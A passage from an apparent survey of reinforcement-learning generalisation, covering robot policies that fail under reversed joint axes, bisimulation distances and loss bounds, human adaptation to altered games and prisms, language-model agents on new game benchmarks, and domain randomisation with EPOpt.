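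A reversed axis changes both the joint readings and torque commands and the numbers that describe the robot's body. Malladi and colleagues changed each separately, although neither change alone describes a valid robot. The policies kept 2.5% of their return when only the readings and commands changed, and 37.6% when only the body's description changed, about as much as they kept on new robots. Misreading the body's description therefore can't explain the whole collapse.

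ModuMorph, a network related to MetaMorph and trained on the same robots, also had this problem, falling from 4336.5 to 54.1. Malladi and colleagues then tested policies released by other researchers for modular robots in a different simulator, reversing only the axes. With the original axes, these policies moved familiar robots an average of 1.356 metres in the commanded direction and new designs 1.143 metres. With reversed axes, the familiar robots moved 0.014 metres, and in 157 of 360 tests they went backwards.

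### Repairing the policy and retraining it

An isomorphism comes with its own repair. If *C<sub>x</sub>* converts the old inputs to the new ones and *C<sub>a</sub>* does the same for actions, the repaired policy is

$$\pi_{\text{repair}}(x') = C_a\big(\pi(C_x^{-1}(x'))\big)$$

One remedy is to convert the input back to the original conventions, run the old network and convert the resulting torques. With the correct conversion, this restored MetaMorph's original return exactly in all 2,400 combinations of policy, robot and description, so the network could evidently still control these robots. A simpler remedy, correcting the averages that the software uses to rescale inputs, raised the score only from 51.6 to 60.0.

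The repair requires both description files, because the conventions used in training can't be determined from the new file alone. It also requires matching each part in one file to its counterpart in the other. When Malladi and colleagues replaced all the names, matching parts by name failed in all 400 cases, while matching them by their physical properties and connections succeeded in all 400. None of these robots had interchangeable limbs, which would have made the match ambiguous.

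Training on varied descriptions can reduce the need for such a repair. Malladi and colleagues trained three more MetaMorph policies, giving the robot randomly chosen axis directions in half of the episodes.

| | Standard training | Varied axes |
|---|---|---|
| Return, original descriptions | 4030.6 | 3606.3 |
| Return, reversed axes | 146.6 | 2911.8 |
| Share retained, reversed axes | 3.6% | 80.6% |
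| Share retained, all three changes | 1.9% | 30.9% |
| Return, new robots | 1489.6 | 1491.2 |

Memorising axis patterns doesn't explain the improvement. For the median robot, there was only a 27% chance that the exact pattern used in a test had appeared in training. But the policies scored about 10% lower on the original descriptions, and they still lost most of their return when the zeros and the order of parts changed too. They were also no better at controlling new robots, so coping with new descriptions and with new bodies seem to be largely separate skills.

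All of this evidence comes from simulation, with only three policies per system. For the modular robots, the three policies were networks of different sizes, not repeated training runs of the same network. Malladi and colleagues also don't estimate how often conventions change in practice, and someone who always uses the file from training would never encounter the problem.

### From exact sameness to distance

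Two tasks are either isomorphic or not. A tiny change in the value of one brick usually breaks the isomorphism, even though almost any policy would do equally well in both games. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) replaces this yes-or-no test with a numerical distance.

They start from bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), a homomorphism reduces to bisimulation if actions have to keep their labels. With rewards between 0 and 1, a common version of Ferns and colleagues' distance between states *s* and *t* is

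$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, K_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the difference in immediate reward. *K<sub>d</sub>*, the Kantorovich distance, measures the difference in what happens next. It is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since *d* appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

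Suppose states *s* and *t* each lead to either a good room or a bad room, and the probability of reaching the good room is 0.50 from *s* and 0.51 from *t*. The good room gives 1 point per step forever and the bad room gives nothing, so the distance between the rooms is 1. With γ = 0.99, the distance between *s* and *t* is 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0099. If the good room gives only 0.001 points per step, that distance drops to 0.0000099, even though the probabilities are the same. The measure therefore gives little weight to differences that hardly affect the reward.

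Ferns and colleagues prove that this distance limits the difference between the states' optimal values:

$$(1-\gamma)\,|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

In the example, the optimal values are 49.5 and 50.49. They differ by 0.99, exactly the largest difference that the formula allows.

One can compare two environments by treating them as separate parts of one large MDP and measuring the distances between their states. Ferns and colleagues' distance handles reversed controls poorly because it compares "left" only with "left". Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, instead match each action with the most similar action in the other state. Under their measure, matching states in two isomorphic environments are at distance zero, even when the two environments are a robot before and after someone reverses its joint axes.

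These distances are hard to calculate for realistic tasks. Ferns and colleagues' method requires a complete model of the environment and compares every pair of states. They demonstrated it on a grid of 25 squares, but an Atari console's memory has 2<sup>1024</sup> possible configurations, too many to compare in pairs. The same researchers extended the theory to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012). Others use approximate bisimulation distances as a training objective.

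### How little a small difference guarantees

Ferns and colleagues' inequality concerns the best policy for each state, but someone with a frozen policy needs to know how far that policy's own return can fall. Suppose two environments have the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, but different transitions, *T* and *T*′. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the total variation between their next-state distributions is at most ε. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so ε = 0.01 means that the probability of any set of next states changes by at most one percentage point.

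Let *V* and *V*′ be the values of the same policy π in the two environments. A state's value is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The rewards cancel when we subtract one value from the other:

$$V(s) - V'(s) = \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \Big[ T(s' \mid s,a)\big(V(s') - V'(s')\big) + \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - T'(s' \mid s,a)\big) V'(s') \Big]$$

Let Δ be the largest difference between *V* and *V*′ in any state. The first term inside the brackets then contributes at most γΔ. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε of the probability changes the expected next value by at most ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

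$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing after a change of one percentage point per step.

A more careful argument roughly halves this figure. Imagine both environments running side by side with the same luck wherever possible. At each step they stay together with a probability of at least 0.99, and they can earn different rewards only after they separate. This gives

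$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)\big)} \approx 49.75$$

No tighter bound is possible from γ and ε alone. For example, a robot that earns 1 point per step and never falls has a return of 100 when γ = 0.99. In the changed environment, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a pit and earning nothing from then on. Its return drops to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25, a loss of 49.75. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 point, ε would have to be about 0.0001, or one step in 10,000. The loss is large because small differences add up over a long task, which can also make Malik and colleagues' guarantee useless.

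Total variation is also a poor measure for many simulated robots. In a deterministic simulator, a leg one millimetre longer leads to a slightly different next position. The two outcomes never coincide, so ε is 1, just as it would be if they were metres apart. The Kantorovich distance can avoid this problem by counting nearby positions as similar, provided that a small difference in position has little effect on later rewards.

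### What different measures need to know

Bisimulation is one of many ways to compare tasks. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides these measures into those that compare the tasks themselves and those that compare how agents perform in them. The table lists the main types and what each requires.

| What the measure compares | What it needs | When it is available |
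|---|---|---|
| States, by bisimulation or homomorphism | Transitions and rewards of both tasks, or good estimates | Before transfer |
| Graphs of the two tasks | The same | Before transfer |
| Recorded steps, by how likely the old task is to produce those of the new one ("compliance") | Steps from both tasks, with rewards | Before transfer, once there are data |
| Transitions only | Steps from both tasks, without rewards | Before transfer, once there are data |
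| Rewards only | Both reward functions | Before transfer |
| State spaces only | The number of states and how many the tasks share | Before transfer |
| Learned policies or values | At least partial training in both tasks | After that training |
| Benefit of reusing an old policy, estimated during learning | Trial episodes in the new task | During transfer |
| Benefit of reusing an old policy, measured at the end | Training runs with and without reuse | After transfer |

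Measures that compare only transitions miss a change of goal, and those that compare only rewards can miss a change of body.

Visús and colleagues want measures of task similarity to predict whether experience from an old task will help an agent learn a new one. They consider the benefit measured after transfer the most accurate guide, but it is known too late to help choose which old task to reuse. For the measures available before transfer, there is no theoretical guarantee that even the most similar old task will help. They also doubt that one measure could work for every problem and every method of transfer.

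Two tasks can be close by one measure and far apart by another. Adding a rectangle to the background of Breakout doesn't change how the ball, paddle and bricks behave, so the distance between the original and altered games is zero under a homomorphism measure. But Gamrian and Goldberg's fine-tuned networks needed at least as much training on the altered game as networks trained from scratch, so the games are far apart when distance is measured by the benefit of reusing the old policy.

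### The same distance can mean different losses

The distance between two environments is the same for every policy, but the difficulty of moving between them depends on the policy. When the rod is lengthened from 1 metre to 1.1 metres, for example, a controller with a gain of 10.3 fails and one with a gain of 15 succeeds. Reversing a robot's joint axes leaves it at distance zero from the original by Taylor and colleagues' measure, yet MetaMorph policies with standard training lost 96% of their return after that change, while those trained with varied axes lost 19%.

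A large distance doesn't have to mean a large loss either. Some of Packer and colleagues' extreme physical settings made it easier to push the car up the hill.

The equation for *V* − *V*′ shows where the policy comes in. Applying it again to each later step gives the exact loss from a starting state:

$$V(s_0) - V'(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - T'(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\, V'(s')\Big]$$

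The average is over the states and actions that the policy goes through in the old environment. A change in a part of the maze that the policy never visits causes no loss, but a small change at a doorway it always uses may cause a large one. Predicting the loss with this formula requires *V*′, the policy's value in the new environment. Without a reliable model of that environment, the practical way to estimate *V*′ is to run the policy there.

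## How people cope with the same changes

Swapping a game's left and right keys produces an isomorphic environment, so the best possible score stays the same, but people still play worse. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that players took an average of 1.8 minutes to finish the normal version of a short platform game and close to 3 minutes with the arrow keys reversed. This slowdown is small compared with the 96% of return that the simulated robots' policies lost when their joint axes were reversed.

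But the robots' policies had been trained on one set of axes and could no longer change. Dubey and colleagues recruited different players for each version, so nobody had practised the normal game. The players all had years of experience with keys, ladders and enemies, and could adjust as they played. A comparison with agents therefore has to separate what people already know from how fast they learn.

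### What players know before they start

In the game, a character has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and pink enemies. The only reward comes at the door. Dubey and colleagues didn't tell players the goal. They made altered versions of the game with the same layout and shortest route, and 120 people played each one.

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
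|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is filled, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
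| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Rotating the whole screen by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes.

The pictures helped people guess the goal. Nearly everyone who played the normal game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Many players gave up when all the visual clues were missing, so the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates the difficulty.

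Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important knowledge is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. They rank both above knowing what particular objects mean. But this ranking depends on whether the effects are measured as differences or ratios. Replacing the pictures with plain blocks adds 2.5 minutes, which multiplies the time by 2.4. The version with decoys also hides what the objects mean, so it should be compared with the version with blocks. In that comparison, the decoys add 3.4 minutes but multiply the time by only 1.8. All of this knowledge clearly helps, but it's less clear which kind helps most.

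This game was too large for the learning algorithms of the time, so the team tested an agent on a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. When new textures hid the meaning of its objects, they needed 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent, whose algorithm gives extra reward for surprising situations, needed about 4 million inputs for either version. At the human rate of 3,000 inputs a minute, that is about 22 hours of play.

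The agent learned each version from scratch, so its equal results don't show that it could transfer a policy from one version to the other. It had no prior knowledge of ladders or princesses for the new textures to disrupt. Removing the visual similarity between platforms nearly doubled its learning time. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the network's filters, which process similar-looking things alike from the start.

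People's expectations can also mislead them. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they could find the rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' mistake resembles that of the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, although the players had learned their habit outside the experiment.

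### A program that works out the rules

People also learn games quickly when they can't infer anything from the pictures. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people play simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block, with colours assigned at random for each player. There were 90 games, counting 27 basic games and their variants, each with four to six levels. People generally completed them within about 1,000 actions.

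Tsividis and colleagues built a program, EMPA, to learn in a similar way. It doesn't learn a direct rule from screens to actions. Instead, it repeats four steps:

1. It considers possible rules for the game: how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses.
2. It checks how well these rules explain what has happened so far.
3. It looks for contacts between objects that it hasn't yet seen, and plans how to cause them.
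4. It uses the most probable rules to simulate the results of different actions, and chooses actions that lead towards winning or towards learning something new.

The second step uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{play so far}) \propto P(\text{play so far} \mid \text{rules})\, P(\text{rules})$$

EMPA starts with every set of rules equally likely, so a set's probability later depends on how well it predicts what happens. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible sets.

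This approach makes a new layout much less of a problem, because EMPA can plan a new route as long as the rules stay the same. A policy that has learned only which action to take on each familiar screen has no rules to plan with. In the game Butterflies, the player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, completed the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but failed the fifth even after a million. Tsividis and colleagues attribute the failure to a subtle difference in the arrangement of the obstacles, which caused no trouble for people or EMPA.

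They measured learning efficiency as

$$\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

For example, a player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who completes two levels in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22 of those.

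However, EMPA was given a lot of information that Double DQN was not. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described rules in the same language that the designers had used to write the games. It also assumed that objects affect each other only through contact and that all objects of one kind behave alike. Tsividis and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a measure of how much such knowledge helps, and they leave open whether EMPA would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well.

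Knowing the rules is also not enough without good exploration and planning. When the team replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions, EMPA failed many games because it rarely happened to complete sequences such as fetching a key and then opening a door.

### Advice from other players

People can also learn from someone who has already met a change. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied this with 120 people and a program similar to EMPA. Each person played five of ten games, either with no help or after reading advice from a previous player. The program combined the two sources of evidence:

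$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{play, advice}) \propto P(\text{play} \mid \text{rules})\, P(\text{advice} \mid \text{rules})\, P(\text{rules})$$

A language model estimated how likely a player who believed a particular set of rules would be to write a given piece of advice. Suppose a yellow block is equally likely to be deadly or harmless. If 20% of players who think it's deadly would write "avoid yellow", and 2% of players who think it's harmless would write it by mistake, the warning raises the probability that the block is deadly from 50% to 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%.

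Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. The advice helped least in games that mainly required quick reactions. Double DQN, which received no advice, didn't complete any levels within ten lives.

Wrong advice can persist because it discourages the test that would disprove it. In one game, a person and the program each received a false warning about green blocks. Neither touched the blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average.

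### Prism goggles, longer shins and stilts

In these games, people had to learn new rules. Experiments with prism goggles instead disrupt a skill that people have practised all their lives, reaching for what they see. The prism shifts the whole view sideways, much as turning a robot's camera does. An 18-dioptre prism shifts an object one metre away by 18 centimetres (one centimetre per dioptre). A robot would miss by about the same distance if someone turned its camera by 10 degrees and it didn't correct for the turn.

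People wearing such goggles also miss their targets. In *EEG Theta Dynamics within Frontal and Parietal Cortices for Error Processing*, participants reached for targets through prisms that shifted their view by 5, 10 or 15 degrees. When their hands came into view, they were off by an average of 3.0, 8.0 and 13.8 degrees, respectively. These errors were 60% to 92% of the shift, so the participants had corrected for only part of it.

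In *The effects of prior exposure to prism lenses*, participants pointed at a target through prisms with an average strength of 18 dioptres. Their errors were large at first but fell to normal levels within 60 attempts, even though the prism strength varied.

A short period of practice with prism goggles can make people miss under familiar conditions once the goggles come off. *The ability to maintain rhythm is predictive of ADHD diagnosis and profile* describes a standard test in which people point with their eyes closed, then open them to see where they pointed. After ten attempts with prisms, they typically miss in the opposite direction when they take the goggles off, often to their surprise. *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation* found this after-effect in both light and darkness, following 30, 60 and 90 pointing movements.

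A simple model shows how much the score depends on when it is measured. Suppose a prism shifts the view by 10 degrees and a person corrects a fifth of the remaining error after each attempt:

$$e_{n+1} = 0.8\, e_n$$

The first error is 10 degrees, the second is 8 and the eleventh is about 1.1. Averaged over 60 attempts, the error is only about 0.8 degrees. A frozen policy that doesn't correct itself has an error of 10 degrees every time. The two are equally bad on the first attempt, but the 60-attempt average makes the person look about 12 times better. (Removing the prism after ten attempts would produce an error of 8.9 degrees the other way in this model, though real after-effects can be smaller.)

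Changes to the body also cause errors. Dominici, Daprati and colleagues studied people with achondroplasia, a condition that causes short limbs, before and after surgeons lengthened their lower legs (*Changes in the limb kinematics and walking-distance estimation after shank elongation*, 2009). The participants looked at a target, closed their eyes and tried to walk to it. Before surgery, they did about as well as typically developing participants. Afterwards, they walked significantly shorter distances when aiming for the same targets.

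They could still walk, but they misjudged how far they had gone. Their lower legs swung through a smaller angle than before, so their strides were short for their new leg length. For example, if each step covered 10% less ground than the walker assumed, someone aiming for a target 10 metres away would stop at 9 metres. Dominici and colleagues found similar changes in adults on stilts and linked the errors in both groups to changes in how the parts of the leg moved together.

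*Optimal walking speed following changes in limb geometry* tested adults on stilts that made their lower legs 40 centimetres longer. They took shorter strides relative to their leg length, and used the least energy per metre at roughly the same speed as without stilts. If they had walked like people with naturally longer legs, we would expect that speed to rise with the square root of leg length, or by about 20%. So they could walk on much longer legs without using the gait that would normally suit legs of that length. Many simulated robots fall over after far smaller changes, but people rarely try stilts without some practice, so this isn't a test of zero-shot transfer.

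People's first attempts after a change can be quite poor, and much of their advantage over reinforcement-learning agents comes from correcting mistakes quickly. Some of this correction may involve recognising a familiar kind of situation instead of learning a new response.

### Is the comparison fair?

A person brings far more experience to a new game than an agent trained from scratch. At 16 waking hours a day, a 25-year-old has been awake for about 146,000 hours, while Dubey and colleagues' agent had the equivalent of 22 hours of play. Most of those hours had little to do with platform games, but the person learned about objects, gravity and goals during them.

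Prior knowledge of what the pictures mean can't explain the whole difference, though. Even without the visual clues, people finished Dubey and colleagues' larger game in 20 minutes. They still knew how gravity and the arrow keys worked. A harder version removed this advantage too, by reversing gravity and reassigning the keys at random. The researchers themselves found it extremely hard to complete, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

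The games also suit people, because designers draw spikes that look dangerous and ladders that look climbable. Tsividis and colleagues avoided this by using plain blocks, but objects in their games still push, chase and block one another in ways people know from everyday life. People might lose more of their lead over agents in games with arbitrary rules.

The scoring method can favour people or programs. Long training helps programs when the score measures their final standard of play, and DQN's final score in Breakout was about 560% of the human level. Scoring by learning speed favours people, and Double DQN was more than 1,000 times less efficient than they were in half of Tsividis and colleagues' games. Time pressure favoured the programs, because the games waited for each of their actions but kept moving while people thought. Unlike a frozen policy without memory, people can also keep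 learning during a test, as they could in the HackAtari study.

### Agents built on pretrained language models

Agents built on large language models also start a new game with broad prior knowledge, learned from huge amounts of text and often images. They can keep a record of earlier attempts and use it to choose later actions without changing their weights.

AI models improved very quickly in unfamiliar environments during 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests them in unfamiliar visual environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) gave the best score at the test's release as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September).

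These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features to manage the record of play. So how an agent keeps and uses its experience can make a large difference to its score.

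*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Such rules make general knowledge less useful, for people as well as agents. Each player had five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. The table gives scores as a percentage of a reference score for each game, with extra weight on the hardest games.

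| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the Claude Code harness | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the OpenCode harness | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still outscored the best agent. But they picked the best person in each game from 21 to 30 players after seeing the scores, while each agent's score is an average over three trials. Picking the best of 25 agent trials would probably raise the agent's score too. The average person did much worse than the leading agents, although people weren't allowed to write code and some agents used programs to work out the rules.

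People varied their approach more than the agents did. After an attempt that went worse than the previous one, the top three players in each game set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for a group of agents using Claude Opus 5. These percentages come from only 39 setbacks for people and 238 for agents, many of them from the same players or runs.

The agents' improvement depended on their record of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5's average score fell by 5.1 points from early to late attempts when it kept no record, and rose by 11.4 points when it kept a full one. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from adaptation during the test.

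Half the games changed their characters, objects or layout from one attempt to the next but kept the same rules. With the OpenCode harness, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per attempt when the version stayed the same and 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5's gain fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly better when the version changed.

Language-model agents can also learn shortcuts during these few attempts. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to work out what he likes. GPT-5 Mini kept choosing the first dish on the menu, although the menu changed and the king had rejected some of the dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and inferred that sourness didn't matter to him.

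### Networks trained from scratch on hidden rules

Networks without such pretraining can still fail after small changes. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train networks from scratch on a sorting game. The player moves nine objects of different shapes and colours from a 6-by-6 board into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed. It might assign each colour to a bucket or require the player to remove objects in a certain order. The player loses one point for each forbidden move.

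Mathew and colleagues gave one type of network a map of the board, with separate inputs for each square. They trained it with objects on only half of the squares, arranged like the white squares of a chessboard, then allowed objects on all of them. Its error rate was typically 25% to 35% when objects were on the familiar squares, but for most rules it rose to between 55% and 75% when they appeared on new ones.

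If a rule assigns each quarter of the board to one bucket, choosing buckets at random gives an error rate of 75%. On two such rules, the network did worse than this when objects were in new positions, with error rates above 80%. This is probably because training never adjusted the weights for the empty squares, as can happen with the empty parts of a camera image. A person who had worked out that red objects go in the first bucket would presumably apply that rule on any square.

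A second type of network received a list of objects, each with its colour, shape and position. Mathew and colleagues trained it with nine objects and tested it with 16. Errors rose only modestly for rules that matched colours or shapes to buckets, but often much more for rules about order. The two networks faced different changes, so these tests don't show which is more robust overall.

Earlier training helped the second network learn some new rules. When a new rule combined two simpler ones, the network needed about a fifth as many moves to learn it if it had already trained on both. The first network benefited little from the same training, and training on unrelated rules sometimes slowed both networks' learning. These results concern further learning, since the networks continued to train on the new rule.

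### What the new scores don't settle

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench doesn't make a policy trained on a single game any more robust. A DQN agent that has only played Breakout has no general knowledge of games, no record of its earlier attempts and no way to revise its strategy. If someone raises the paddle, the agent still uses the weights it learned with the paddle in its old position.

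The tests measure how well an agent with broad training learns an unfamiliar game, whereas the altered Atari games measure how well a policy copes when a game it has mastered changes. A closer comparison would be to train a language-model agent on one game until it plays well, then change the game and score its first attempt. Broad pretraining may help in such a test, but it doesn't guarantee success. The robot model π0 builds on a pretrained network, yet it failed most of its household tasks when the camera moved.

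## Training one policy for many variations

If an agent fails because its training environment never varied, the simplest remedy is to train it in varied environments. The usual aim is a single policy that works in many environments without any information about which one it is in.

### Random physics and random textures

In domain randomisation, the simulator starts each episode by drawing random values for settings such as friction, motor strength, sensor delay or wall colour from ranges chosen by the designer. A standard algorithm such as PPO updates the policy as usual. Because the settings vary between episodes, the algorithm raises the average return across those ranges instead of the return in one environment.

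Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, reasoning that if the simulator varied enough, the real world might look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter. The network was an object detector, not a policy trained by reward, but robotics researchers soon randomised physics in the same way to train policies.

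*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained in simulation without randomisation or noise made the real robot vibrate strongly and fall immediately. In one simulated comparison, such a policy had a survival rate of 95%, against 91% and 94% for two policies trained with randomisation. Its simulated test also left out the randomisation, so the score did not reveal the problem.

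### How wide to make the range

Packer and colleagues trained a hopper with PPO, and it often failed even with bodies from its training range. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) is therefore too optimistic in saying that a policy can perform in a new environment if the randomised range covers that environment's true settings.

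A wider range covers more environments, but it also makes learning harder and can make the policy overcautious. Both *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describe this trade-off. A robot that can't tell whether it is on ice or rubber may take short, careful steps on both.

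*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how closely a humanoid robot followed commands to walk forward at a given speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second after training on a narrow range of variations, 0.20 on a medium range and 0.27 on a wide one. Errors in sideways and turning speed hardly differed between the ranges. The team had tuned the medium range to this robot, so the same ranges may not suit another robot.

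The drop in performance can be much larger. Chiappa and colleagues' plain ant policy lost most of its return on nearly normal bodies when it was trained on a wide range of body shapes.

The choice of learning algorithm seems to matter less. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model) on 18 control tasks, using five widths of randomisation. They tested each policy both near the normal settings and further away. All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none had a consistent advantage. The benefit depended on the task, the width of randomisation and how far the test settings were from normal.

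*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the real robot's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations of settings, which can teach a policy to ignore information that matters. For example, if a simulator pairs a heavy torso with the inertia of a light one, a slow response to a push no longer indicates a heavy robot.

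### Preparing for the worst case

An average can hide a few disastrous environments. Robust optimisation instead looks for the policy that does best in its worst permitted environment. With *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) as the return of policy π in context *c*, and *U* as the set of permitted contexts, the two objectives are

$$\text{average case: } \max_\pi \sum_c p(c)\,J_c(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_\pi \min_{c \in U} J_c(\pi)$$

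Suppose a delivery robot walks on a dry floor in 90% of episodes and on ice in the other 10%, and can take long or short strides.

| Policy | Dry floor | Ice | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 100 | 20 | 92 | 20 |
| Short strides | 80 | 70 | 79 | 70 |

Long strides give better results than short ones on average, but worse results in the worst case. Either choice can be reasonable. An owner who can pick up a fallen robot might prefer the higher average, while one whose robot carries glass might prefer short strides.

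The worst case also depends heavily on what the designer puts in *U*. Suppose the designer adds an oil-covered floor, on which long strides earn 10 and short strides earn 5. Long strides now have the higher worst-case reward, 10 against 5, even if no robot ever walks on oil and short strides are far better on ice.

A robust MDP applies the same idea to transitions. It allows a set of transition functions instead of a single one, and each action's value assumes the worst of them:

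$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{T \in U} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

In this version, the worst transition can differ from one step to the next. The robot plans as if every patch of floor will be slippery in whichever way hurts its performance most, which is more pessimistic than assuming one bad floor for the whole episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that most results in this field concern linear systems or MDPs with finitely many states, which often can't represent realistic robots well.

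### EPOpt and the worst tenth

EPOpt, Rajeswaran and colleagues' method, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It maximises the average return over the worst share ε of environments. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical values, such as torso mass and friction, and run the policy once with each.
2. Rank the 240 episodes by return.
3. Keep the worst share. With ε = 0.1, this is 24 episodes.
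4. Update the policy using only those episodes.

The ranking compares single episodes, so an unlucky start in an easy environment can also put an episode in the worst group.

For the delivery robot, half of the worst 20% of episodes are on ice and half are on dry floors. Long strides average 60 over these episodes, and short strides average 75. When the worst 50% of episodes are counted, only a fifth are on ice, and long strides average 84 while short strides average 78. The better choice changes from short to long strides when ε, the fraction of episodes counted, rises above 0.35.

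Rajeswaran and colleagues tested several values of ε on the hopper over a grid of physical settings. The 10th percentile is the return that 90% of results exceed.

| Episodes used for updates | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

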